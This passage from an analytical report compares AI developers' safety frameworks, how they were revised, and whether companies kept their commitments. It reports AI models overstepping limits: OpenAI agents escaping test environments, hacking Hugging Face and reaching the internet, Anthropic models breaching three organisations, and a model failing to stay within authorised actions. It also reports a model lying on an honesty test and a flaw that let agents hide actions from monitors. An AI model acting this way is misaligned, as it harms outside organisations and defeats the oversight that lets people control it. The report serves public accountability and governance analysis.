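The revisions up to that point were small, and some tightened requirements while others loosened them. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy updates page that it fell short of some requirements in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the testing interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The old policy also mentioned a safety buffer for a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic had not designed its tests in one field to establish this buffer. It changed the policy to note that it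 could not yet predict such a buffer with confidence.

Version 2.1, in March 2025, was more precise. It divided the threshold for automating AI research into two and added one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction.

Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Until then, the only insiders the standard had explicitly excluded from those Anthropic must guard against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but made it in the same month that it put ASL-3 safeguards into use. As with the testing interval, Anthropic loosened the requirement at about the time it began to constrain the company.

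### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and was a complete rewrite. The table draws mainly on GovAI's comparison of the old and new texts.

| | Before | Version 3.0 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied promise to pause if risks were unacceptable | No such promise | Looser |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Required, whatever competitors do | Unchanged or slightly stricter |
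| Security against theft by states | Required at higher levels | Recommended for the whole industry | Looser |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds | One threshold, the later of the two | Looser |
| Types of risk | Included radiological and nuclear weapons | Drops those and adds sabotage by AI | Mixed |
| Reporting | Mostly on individual models | Regular reports on overall risk | Stricter |
| Competitors' better safeguards | No promise to match them | Promise to try, if the cost is comparable | Stricter |

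The security row shows how a commitment became a recommendation. Under the old policy, Anthropic would eventually have had to protect its models' weights against theft by states, a standard that the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4. Version 3.0 lists this protection among its recommendations for all frontier developers. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" these recommendations but does not promise to follow them if other developers do not.

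The main addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. In it, the company has to explain what dangerous things its models can do, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains and why it is going ahead despite that risk. The report also covers models that only Anthropic's staff use, if the company decides that they add significant risk. According to GovAI, no other frontier developer did this in a structured way.

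Anthropic had to get outside review of these reports only if the model was "highly capable" and the company judged that it had significantly redacted the report. "Highly capable" roughly meant that the model could replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter to international security. The company said that none of its models yet met the conditions, though it was already running trial reviews.

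Version 3.0 also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on and does not treat as hard commitments. One early goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects on information security, which a company can achieve just by starting them. A harder goal was to have an internal method that found at least as many serious weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The bug bounty pays outsiders for finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this harder goal in October 2026, almost three months early, by its own assessment.

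Anthropic removed one of its AI research thresholds at a convenient time. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model with harmful goals of its own and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. The remaining AI research threshold applies when AI compresses two years of progress into one.

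Anthropic still followed part of the commitment it dropped. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

### The argument over the pause promise

Anthropic's main justification is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it stopped while less careful competitors continued, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might be no safer.

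Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended it at length. One of his arguments is that a rigid promise distorts the judgements needed to apply it. If a test gave an unclear result, and a verdict of "dangerous" would stop the company's main project for a year, staff interpreting the test would be under pressure to find the model below the threshold. The public would then get a misleading picture of the risk.

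Test results are often unclear. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

Anthropic's record only partly supports the argument about incentives. With biological weapons, it treated doubtful cases as dangerous and adopted the stricter safeguards, although the promise gave it a reason not to. But those safeguards turned out to be affordable. The incentive would be stronger if crossing a threshold meant a pause or a very expensive safeguard, and Anthropic had not yet clearly faced that situation with any model.

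Karnofsky also argues that some of the old goals were unachievable. Even ASL-3 took a great deal of effort, and RAND considers its highest standard, Security Level 5, "currently not possible". But the requirement that Anthropic turned into a recommendation was Level 4, so RAND's judgment about Level 5 doesn't show that the change was necessary. Anthropic's more cautious claim, that some higher safeguards might prove impossible without collective action, is easier to defend.

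His remaining argument is that the policy worked. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The classifiers make it harder to find jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards. Anthropic says that the policy pushed it to develop them and that some other companies have since adopted similar ones. This is good evidence for the forcing function, one of the three goals Karnofsky set out for such policies. But Anthropic developed the classifiers under the old policy, when a missing safeguard was supposed to stop a launch. Their success therefore supports strict requirements at least as much as the non-binding goals that replaced some of them.

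Critics reply that a promise does not bind a company that can revise it at will. Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, so it withdrew the most demanding promises before they applied. GovAI reports that some people lost trust in Anthropic because the promise to pause had seemed more binding than it was and the company had not corrected that impression. Karnofsky calls the move away from "implied" commitments to pause the biggest change in version 3.0, but some critics say the old commitment was stronger than "implied" suggests.

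The critics' point doesn't show that the whole policy was worthless. Anthropic could have revised ASL-3 away too, but it built the safeguards, although it narrowed the security standard. The danger is that each revision makes the next one less embarrassing, so the promise constrains the company less.

GovAI at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, mainly because of the change to Anthropic's commitment to pause, but viewed it more favourably after studying the text. It points out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards and only weakened its commitment to stronger ones in the future. It had also doubted that the company would pause. Still, it thinks a pause would have been a convincing signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that a report in which the company admits unacceptable risk but justifies a release would not have the same effect.

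It also suggests easy promises that Anthropic could have made without waiting for anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing a model above a certain level of ability. The difficulty of acting alone explains why Anthropic might drop a demanding commitment, but not why it would leave out easy ones like these.

### Anthropic's later revisions

Version 3.2, in April 2026, strengthened verification by giving more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. The Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, and Anthropic has to brief it regularly. Version 3.1, earlier that month, stated explicitly that Anthropic can pause whenever it sees fit, but this doesn't commit the company to anything.

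Version 3.1 also clarified the threshold for automated research. Some readers had thought it would be met when AI doubled researchers' productivity, but Anthropic meant a doubling of the overall pace of progress. Progress also depends on computing power, so researchers could become twice as productive well before progress was twice as fast. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists further changes that year to the rules on redactions and review.

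In November, METR published an outside review of that report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the call was close, because the public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 and METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

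Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. This arrangement improves on self-reporting, although Anthropic still controlled some of what the public could read. The redacted material included forecasts for future models.

Those forecasts became important on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic stated in a filing to the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that the policy allows this because the threshold requires only that Anthropic "observe or expect" the doubling. This makes the rule stricter, because it can apply before progress has sped up. But readers couldn't check Anthropic's judgement without the forecasts.

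At this point, Version 3.0 and its successors require Anthropic to pursue its Roadmap goals, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. The old policy would have required an affirmative case at an earlier stage, so the February rewrite made a practical difference in less than nine months.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then announced voluntary steps that went further. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company hopes "to formalize" them over time. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that they include delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks and trying out a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next generation. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days, and he wants the authorities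 to be able to stop a company from training or deploying a model whose safeguards don't match its abilities. This is close to the pause promise Anthropic dropped, except that a government would enforce it on every frontier developer.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Like Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was a "living document". OpenAI replaced it with a second version in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the new text has stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently reducing a risk and clearer guidance on testing and disclosure.

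The new version of OpenAI's framework also allows riskier releases. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium risk", but could now release even a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. This exception is a clearer case of loosening than the change in the ordinary limit, which is hard to measure because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while OpenAI now sorts models by their abilities and then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

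OpenAI also changed which dangers it tracks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It no longer covers persuasion, which was on the 2023 list. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that a danger must now be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Even a serious danger doesn't qualify if nobody has learned to measure it.

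*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's comparison of the two versions, judges the second better organised and much better on how OpenAI's internal use of its models handles misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend). But it says the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how certain OpenAI must be that they work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's claim of stronger requirements and this criticism can both be right, since a company can describe its safeguards in more detail without promising how well they will work.

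In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again. Its upcoming model Astra might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. The company said it was already applying tougher safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that its new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing power. OpenAI therefore seems to have tightened its practices before it tightened the text of its framework.

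A company that changes a threshold just as a model reaches it could be correcting a poor guess from 2023 or escaping an inconvenient duty. Outsiders can tell which only if they can compare the old and new texts and read the reasons for the change. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new version of the framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it contains, tests and monitors models from training to release, but not under the framework's name.

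### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025. Meta published its first in February 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft the same month and replaced it with a full version that August.

The widest comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI. It scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

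They also calculated that a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. If there were only two criteria and two companies, for example, and each company scored 100% on a different criterion and zero on the other, each would score 50% overall. A company that matched the best score on both criteria would get 100%.

| Area | Best of all peers | Median |
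|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% |
| Safeguards | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could adopt models from other industries and need no new science. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Technical uncertainty can't explain much of this, though it better explains the weak risk analysis, where even the best practices combined reached only 39%.

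All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. They also hedged important steps, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider." Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better suited to helping companies improve their own practices than to helping outsiders hold them to account.

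Their before-and-after comparison found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. Revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind changed "would" to "may", removed a "2x" benchmark, and added wording that allows risk to be judged relative to competitors. A company that says it "may" act breaks no promise by doing nothing, and a threshold without a number is easier to interpret generously. The researchers add that unless companies list their changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily distinguish sensible adaptation from retreat. Anthropic publishes such lists, which makes its loosening easier to find than its competitors'.

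This before-and-after evidence covers too few companies to show an industry trend. The scores also measure what the frameworks contain, not what the companies do, so a company could raise its score by copying a competitor's commitment without following it. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, and other experts might weight the criteria differently. Because the study came out before version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, the company's 34% reflects neither the removal of the pause promise nor the Risk Reports.

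### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's policy has always had an exception for what competitors do, but the exception has grown. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. From 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though it would also make a significant effort to persuade the US government to act. That exception was in a footnote, while the contents list of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes an appendix on competitors.

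Anthropic also changed its starting point. It used to promise strict safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if competitors did less. Now it promises less and will add the strictest safeguards only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Two companies that start with strict safeguards under the old rule have no reason to lower them, whereas two that start with weaker ones under the new rule can each wait indefinitely for the other. However, the old rule also allowed a single careless competitor to release everyone else from their promises.

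Other developers have similar clauses. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. Meta's first framework set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that only matched what was already available might not meet them.

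A comparison with competitors can be reasonable, because withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But it can also let risk rise across the whole industry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every company may release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market. After ten releases at that limit, the newest model would be about 2.6 times as risky as the original riskiest model, and no company would have broken the rule. Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of collective weakening. A fixed limit on total risk would prevent it, but might also require a company to stop while its competitors continued.

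### Scoring the changes

The table gives scores for Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026 and OpenAI's framework from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI's scores end in 2025 because no later version has a published text to compare.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Looser on pausing and future safeguards, much the same on existing ones | Clearer on safeguards, looser on what it may release |
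| Coverage | Mixed: adds sabotage and some internal models, drops radiological and nuclear weapons | Mixed: adds misalignment in internal use, drops persuasion |
| Verification | Stricter | Still mostly internal |
| Sanctions | Little change | Little change |

For Google DeepMind and xAI, SaferAI's comparison supports a score only for requirements, where each loosened at least some of its wording.

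Anthropic's changes resemble SBTi's revision of its climate standard, which tightened verification but loosened several requirements. They also fit the Canadian mining pattern fairly well, because writing a report costs far less than a long pause or security against foreign intelligence agencies. ASL-3 is the main exception, since it was expensive and Anthropic kept it.

None of the frameworks has a sanction like the fines and closures that backed up INPO's inspections. The most serious consequence Anthropic gives for missing a Roadmap goal is that failure would "reflect poorly" on the company. A California law now allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but Anthropic and OpenAI have each written separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices the law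 does not require, while the new document applies the relevant parts to legal requirements. If regulators enforce only the legal documents, a company could weaken its more ambitious voluntary promises without risking a fine.

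## Whether AI developers did what they had promised

A developer's conduct can be more or less careful than its framework requires. Outsiders have compared AI developers' conduct with their 2023 promises to the White House, their 2024 promises at a summit in Seoul, and their own frameworks. In 2026, some developers' models broke into other organisations' computers, and those developers had to decide whether to stop work.

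### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the American government in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to search their models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and make AI-generated images and audio identifiable.

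*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies. It broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted word for word from the White House text, and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that a company met each one. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the other cases.

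The average score was about 53%. OpenAI did best, with 83%, and Apple did worst, with 13%.

| Signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13% |

The later signatories' low scores fit the pattern of adverse selection, but some of the commitments were a poor fit for these companies. Several of them mostly don't develop models, so they had few model weights to protect. The researchers suspect that the July 2023 group's business practices were already closer to the commitments before signing. If so, that group's high scores are weak evidence that signing changed anything.

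The best-kept promise was to make AI-generated content identifiable, with an average of 92%. Many companies earned those points only because they don't make images or audio, but the eight that do still averaged 84%. The worst-kept was protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (One passage of the paper gives 23%, but 17% is the figure that fits the company scores it describes.)

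These scores measure public disclosure, so a company that kept a promise without publishing evidence got a zero. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it. But companies have little reason to keep secret their rewards for outsiders who report flaws, since a reward works only if people know about it. That commitment still had the second-lowest score, 34%, and eight companies scored zero on it.

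The scoring could also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for any step that fitted a commitment, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

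### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they had a deadline. Sixteen companies signed them in May 2024 and four joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to include the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable (Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*).

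The table combines two lists from METR, one in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from around the deadline, and the other in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from December 2025.

| | Original sixteen | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Framework around the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic |
| Draft around the deadline, full version in August 2025 | xAI | |
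| Framework by December 2025 | | Nvidia |
| Only a narrower document | IBM, Samsung | |
| Nothing by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks by the end of the month they signed. Most of the other companies followed within nine months, though no law then required them to. This is fairly good evidence that a public promise with a date can widen a code's coverage quickly. The promise had less effect on companies that were willing to miss the date. *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) reported in May 2025 that xAI had also missed its own deadline for the final version of its framework.

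Signatories had promised to do more than publish a document. Their strictest promise, as quoted by Zhang and colleagues, was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve published frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies, fewer than a third of the twenty signatories, had put both kinds of condition in writing: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

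Around the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that tracks AI companies' promises, had similarly found that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to fulfil every part of the commitments.

### Did companies break their own frameworks?

Frameworks contain more specific rules than either set of government commitments, and outsiders have accused several companies of breaking those rules. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three cases that the Midas Project investigated.

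The xAI case is the easiest to judge, because xAI had set a numerical limit. Its August 2025 framework ruled out releasing a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI answered that the limit didn't apply because the model was for writing code. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is, if anything, a greater danger when it acts on a computer than when it only chats. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. The limit may have made xAI improve the model, or xAI may have aimed just below the limit.

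OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what its Preparedness Framework required when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. This was the first model OpenAI classified as "High" for cyberattack ability, and critics argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own goals. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

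The dispute with Google was about whether it had tested the right model. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". That same month Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini model, and the score on a test of abstract reasoning rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, but has not proved this.

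All three companies defended themselves by reading their own rules narrowly, and no independent body could decide whether they were right. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the frontier developers' voluntary commitments as "failing" on accountability because Rost found no outside body that can see what a company does, make it explain itself and impose consequences. The rating is one analyst's judgement, and California's power to fine developers is now a partial exception, but the three disputes fit it well.

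The Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases can't show how often companies follow their frameworks. Even in the OpenAI case, the company partly complied by classifying its own model as "High", which exposed it to the criticism. Precise rules also make a company easier to accuse. If xAI had promised only to release models that were "acceptably honest", nobody could have shown that 71.9% broke the promise. The vague wording that Stelling and colleagues criticised protects other companies from such accusations.

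### Models that broke out

The most serious tests of developers' conduct came from accidents involving agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

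OpenAI stopped work several times. The details of the summer halts come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. In reinforcement learning, which appears in the table, a model learns from rewards for its actions.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What had just happened | Did its framework require this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Running frontier models in research systems if they could execute code or use internet tools | Its models hacked Hugging Face | No clear trigger |
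| By mid-August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | The hack, and signs that its upcoming model Astra might be "Critical" for cyberattacks | Unclear |
| August | Many Astra training and testing jobs, until they met stricter security rules | It decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical | Largely yes |
| September | Training and internal use of its frontier models, for 11 days | A research model reached the internet | No clear trigger |

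OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and it was still on hold when the company announced the two-week pause.

### What made OpenAI stop

OpenAI's framework best explains why the company halted work on Astra. As METR quotes it, the framework requires sufficient safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. If Astra was Critical, continuing without those safeguards would have broken the rule. OpenAI halted work when it thought Astra might be Critical, so it was at least as strict as the framework required.

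The framework does much less to explain the July halt. Its capability thresholds depend on what a model can do, not on whether it has escaped. OpenAI stopped the riskiest work immediately after the hack, before reaching its conclusion about Astra. The September halt also followed an escape.

OpenAI's own explanations also point to the hack. Its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the incident showed the company had underestimated its models' ability to carry out real cyberattacks, and that it was tightening its safety requirements as a result. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tied the August pause to a commitment to step in when models' capabilities outpace the company's ability to keep them safe. That commitment is a general principle, much looser than a rule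 with a threshold.

Fear of liability or bad publicity could also have led to these halts. A company whose agents have broken into someone else's computers would find a second break-in much harder to excuse. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI and other developers were under increased scrutiny. These motives are hard to separate from sincere concern for safety, because all of them would lead a company to contain its agents and say it had learned from the incident. The July halt does suggest that the incident mattered more than any written threshold.

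Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved another release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. A framework is supposed to work this way, with a test result stopping a release before anyone is harmed. But the report doesn't show that a specific rule required the decision, and OpenAI's agents had already caused two incidents.

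Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In a post of 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, although by then its policy no longer contained a promise to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose policies are worded quite differently, thus both stopped some work after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Two companies are a small sample, but this is what one would expect if incidents had more influence than policy wording.

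### Weaker promises, stricter conduct

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (7 July 2026) reported on the latest safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. These are four of the six companies that had put both kinds of halt in writing by December 2025. The institute chose the reviewers, who include prominent critics of the industry. A more sympathetic panel might have judged some of the changes less harshly, but Anthropic's change is clear from its own text.

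OpenAI stopped important research later that month. Some of the most important decisions developers made in 2026 were more cautious than their documents alone would have led readers to expect, since those documents implied less caution than in 2025.

OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It accepted these while a competitor was apparently speeding up, to judge by the title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would easily discard their frameworks once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced returns, as Gallagher recounts. They were largely right about the promises to pause, but OpenAI's account of its security standards is evidence against their prediction.

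The halts were short, however. Of the two whose length OpenAI has given, one lasted two weeks and the other 11 days. Such short halts don't refute Anthropic's argument against a developer pausing alone, which matters most for a pause that might last many months.

OpenAI also decided for itself when each halt should end. It resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, so the public could not question the decision beforehand. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some escaped and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

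Outsiders could check only part of this. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, The Straits Times reports.

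The Astra decision is the best evidence from 2026 for the incrementalist argument. OpenAI had defined a Critical level years before it had a model that might reach it. When one did, the company already had a test to run, a name for the result and a rule that called for stronger safeguards during development. This is close to the forcing function that Karnofsky described. OpenAI might still have restricted Astra without the framework, given the hack a few weeks earlier, so the case shows that a threshold can help but not how much.

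The other halts support the argument less. Its defenders expect experience to lead to stricter promises, and those promises to lead to more careful conduct. In 2026, developers became more careful after accidents, but the promises to pause had become weaker. A halt after an accident is also not a good substitute for a promise to halt before one. Hugging Face could repair its systems, and OpenAI could learn from the attack. If a model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, its developer might not have a similar chance to learn.

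OpenAI's stricter practices could still end up in its framework. The company now expects staff to pause an activity if its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary and the on-call teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is stricter than many published pause commitments because it calls for a pause even when staff are unsure whether the breach is real. If OpenAI's planned rewrite of the framework makes the 30-minute rule a public commitment, stricter conduct will have led to stricter text, whereas incrementalists usually describe stricter text leading to stricter conduct.

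## Laws and government pledges built on the AI frameworks

Defenders of the frameworks also expect them to lead to binding rules, and in a literal sense they have. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to have a framework. *SB 53* (2025) states in its opening findings that major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

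### How much California's law demands

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they handle ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of model weights, and the risks of models that only their own staff use. Much of this was already in the voluntary frameworks.

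Legislators added duties that a company's own policy can't create. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody's life is in immediate danger. They may not make materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks, or punish safety staff who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

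But the company decides what goes in the framework. It has to describe how it sets its thresholds, but the law doesn't limit how high they may be. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". SB 53 therefore sets a minimum standard for disclosure but not for safety, and a developer could comply by setting lax thresholds and keeping to them.

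The law may also miss some capable models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and codes, counts only three models that used more than 10²⁶ operations, based on estimates from May 2026. About fifteen more used at least 10²⁵, enough to bring them under the European Union's strictest rules for AI models. Developers often keep their computing figures secret, so the true counts could be higher.

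### What New York, Illinois and the EU added

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from the frameworks | Published framework with thresholds and safeguards | Same | Same ten topics as California | Framework, risk assessment and safeguards |
| Outside checks | Optional | Optional | Independent audit every year | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
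| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for frameworks and audits | Legal duties behind the code since August 2025 |
| What a company must live up to | Its own framework | Its own framework | Its own framework | General legal duties, and the code if it signs |

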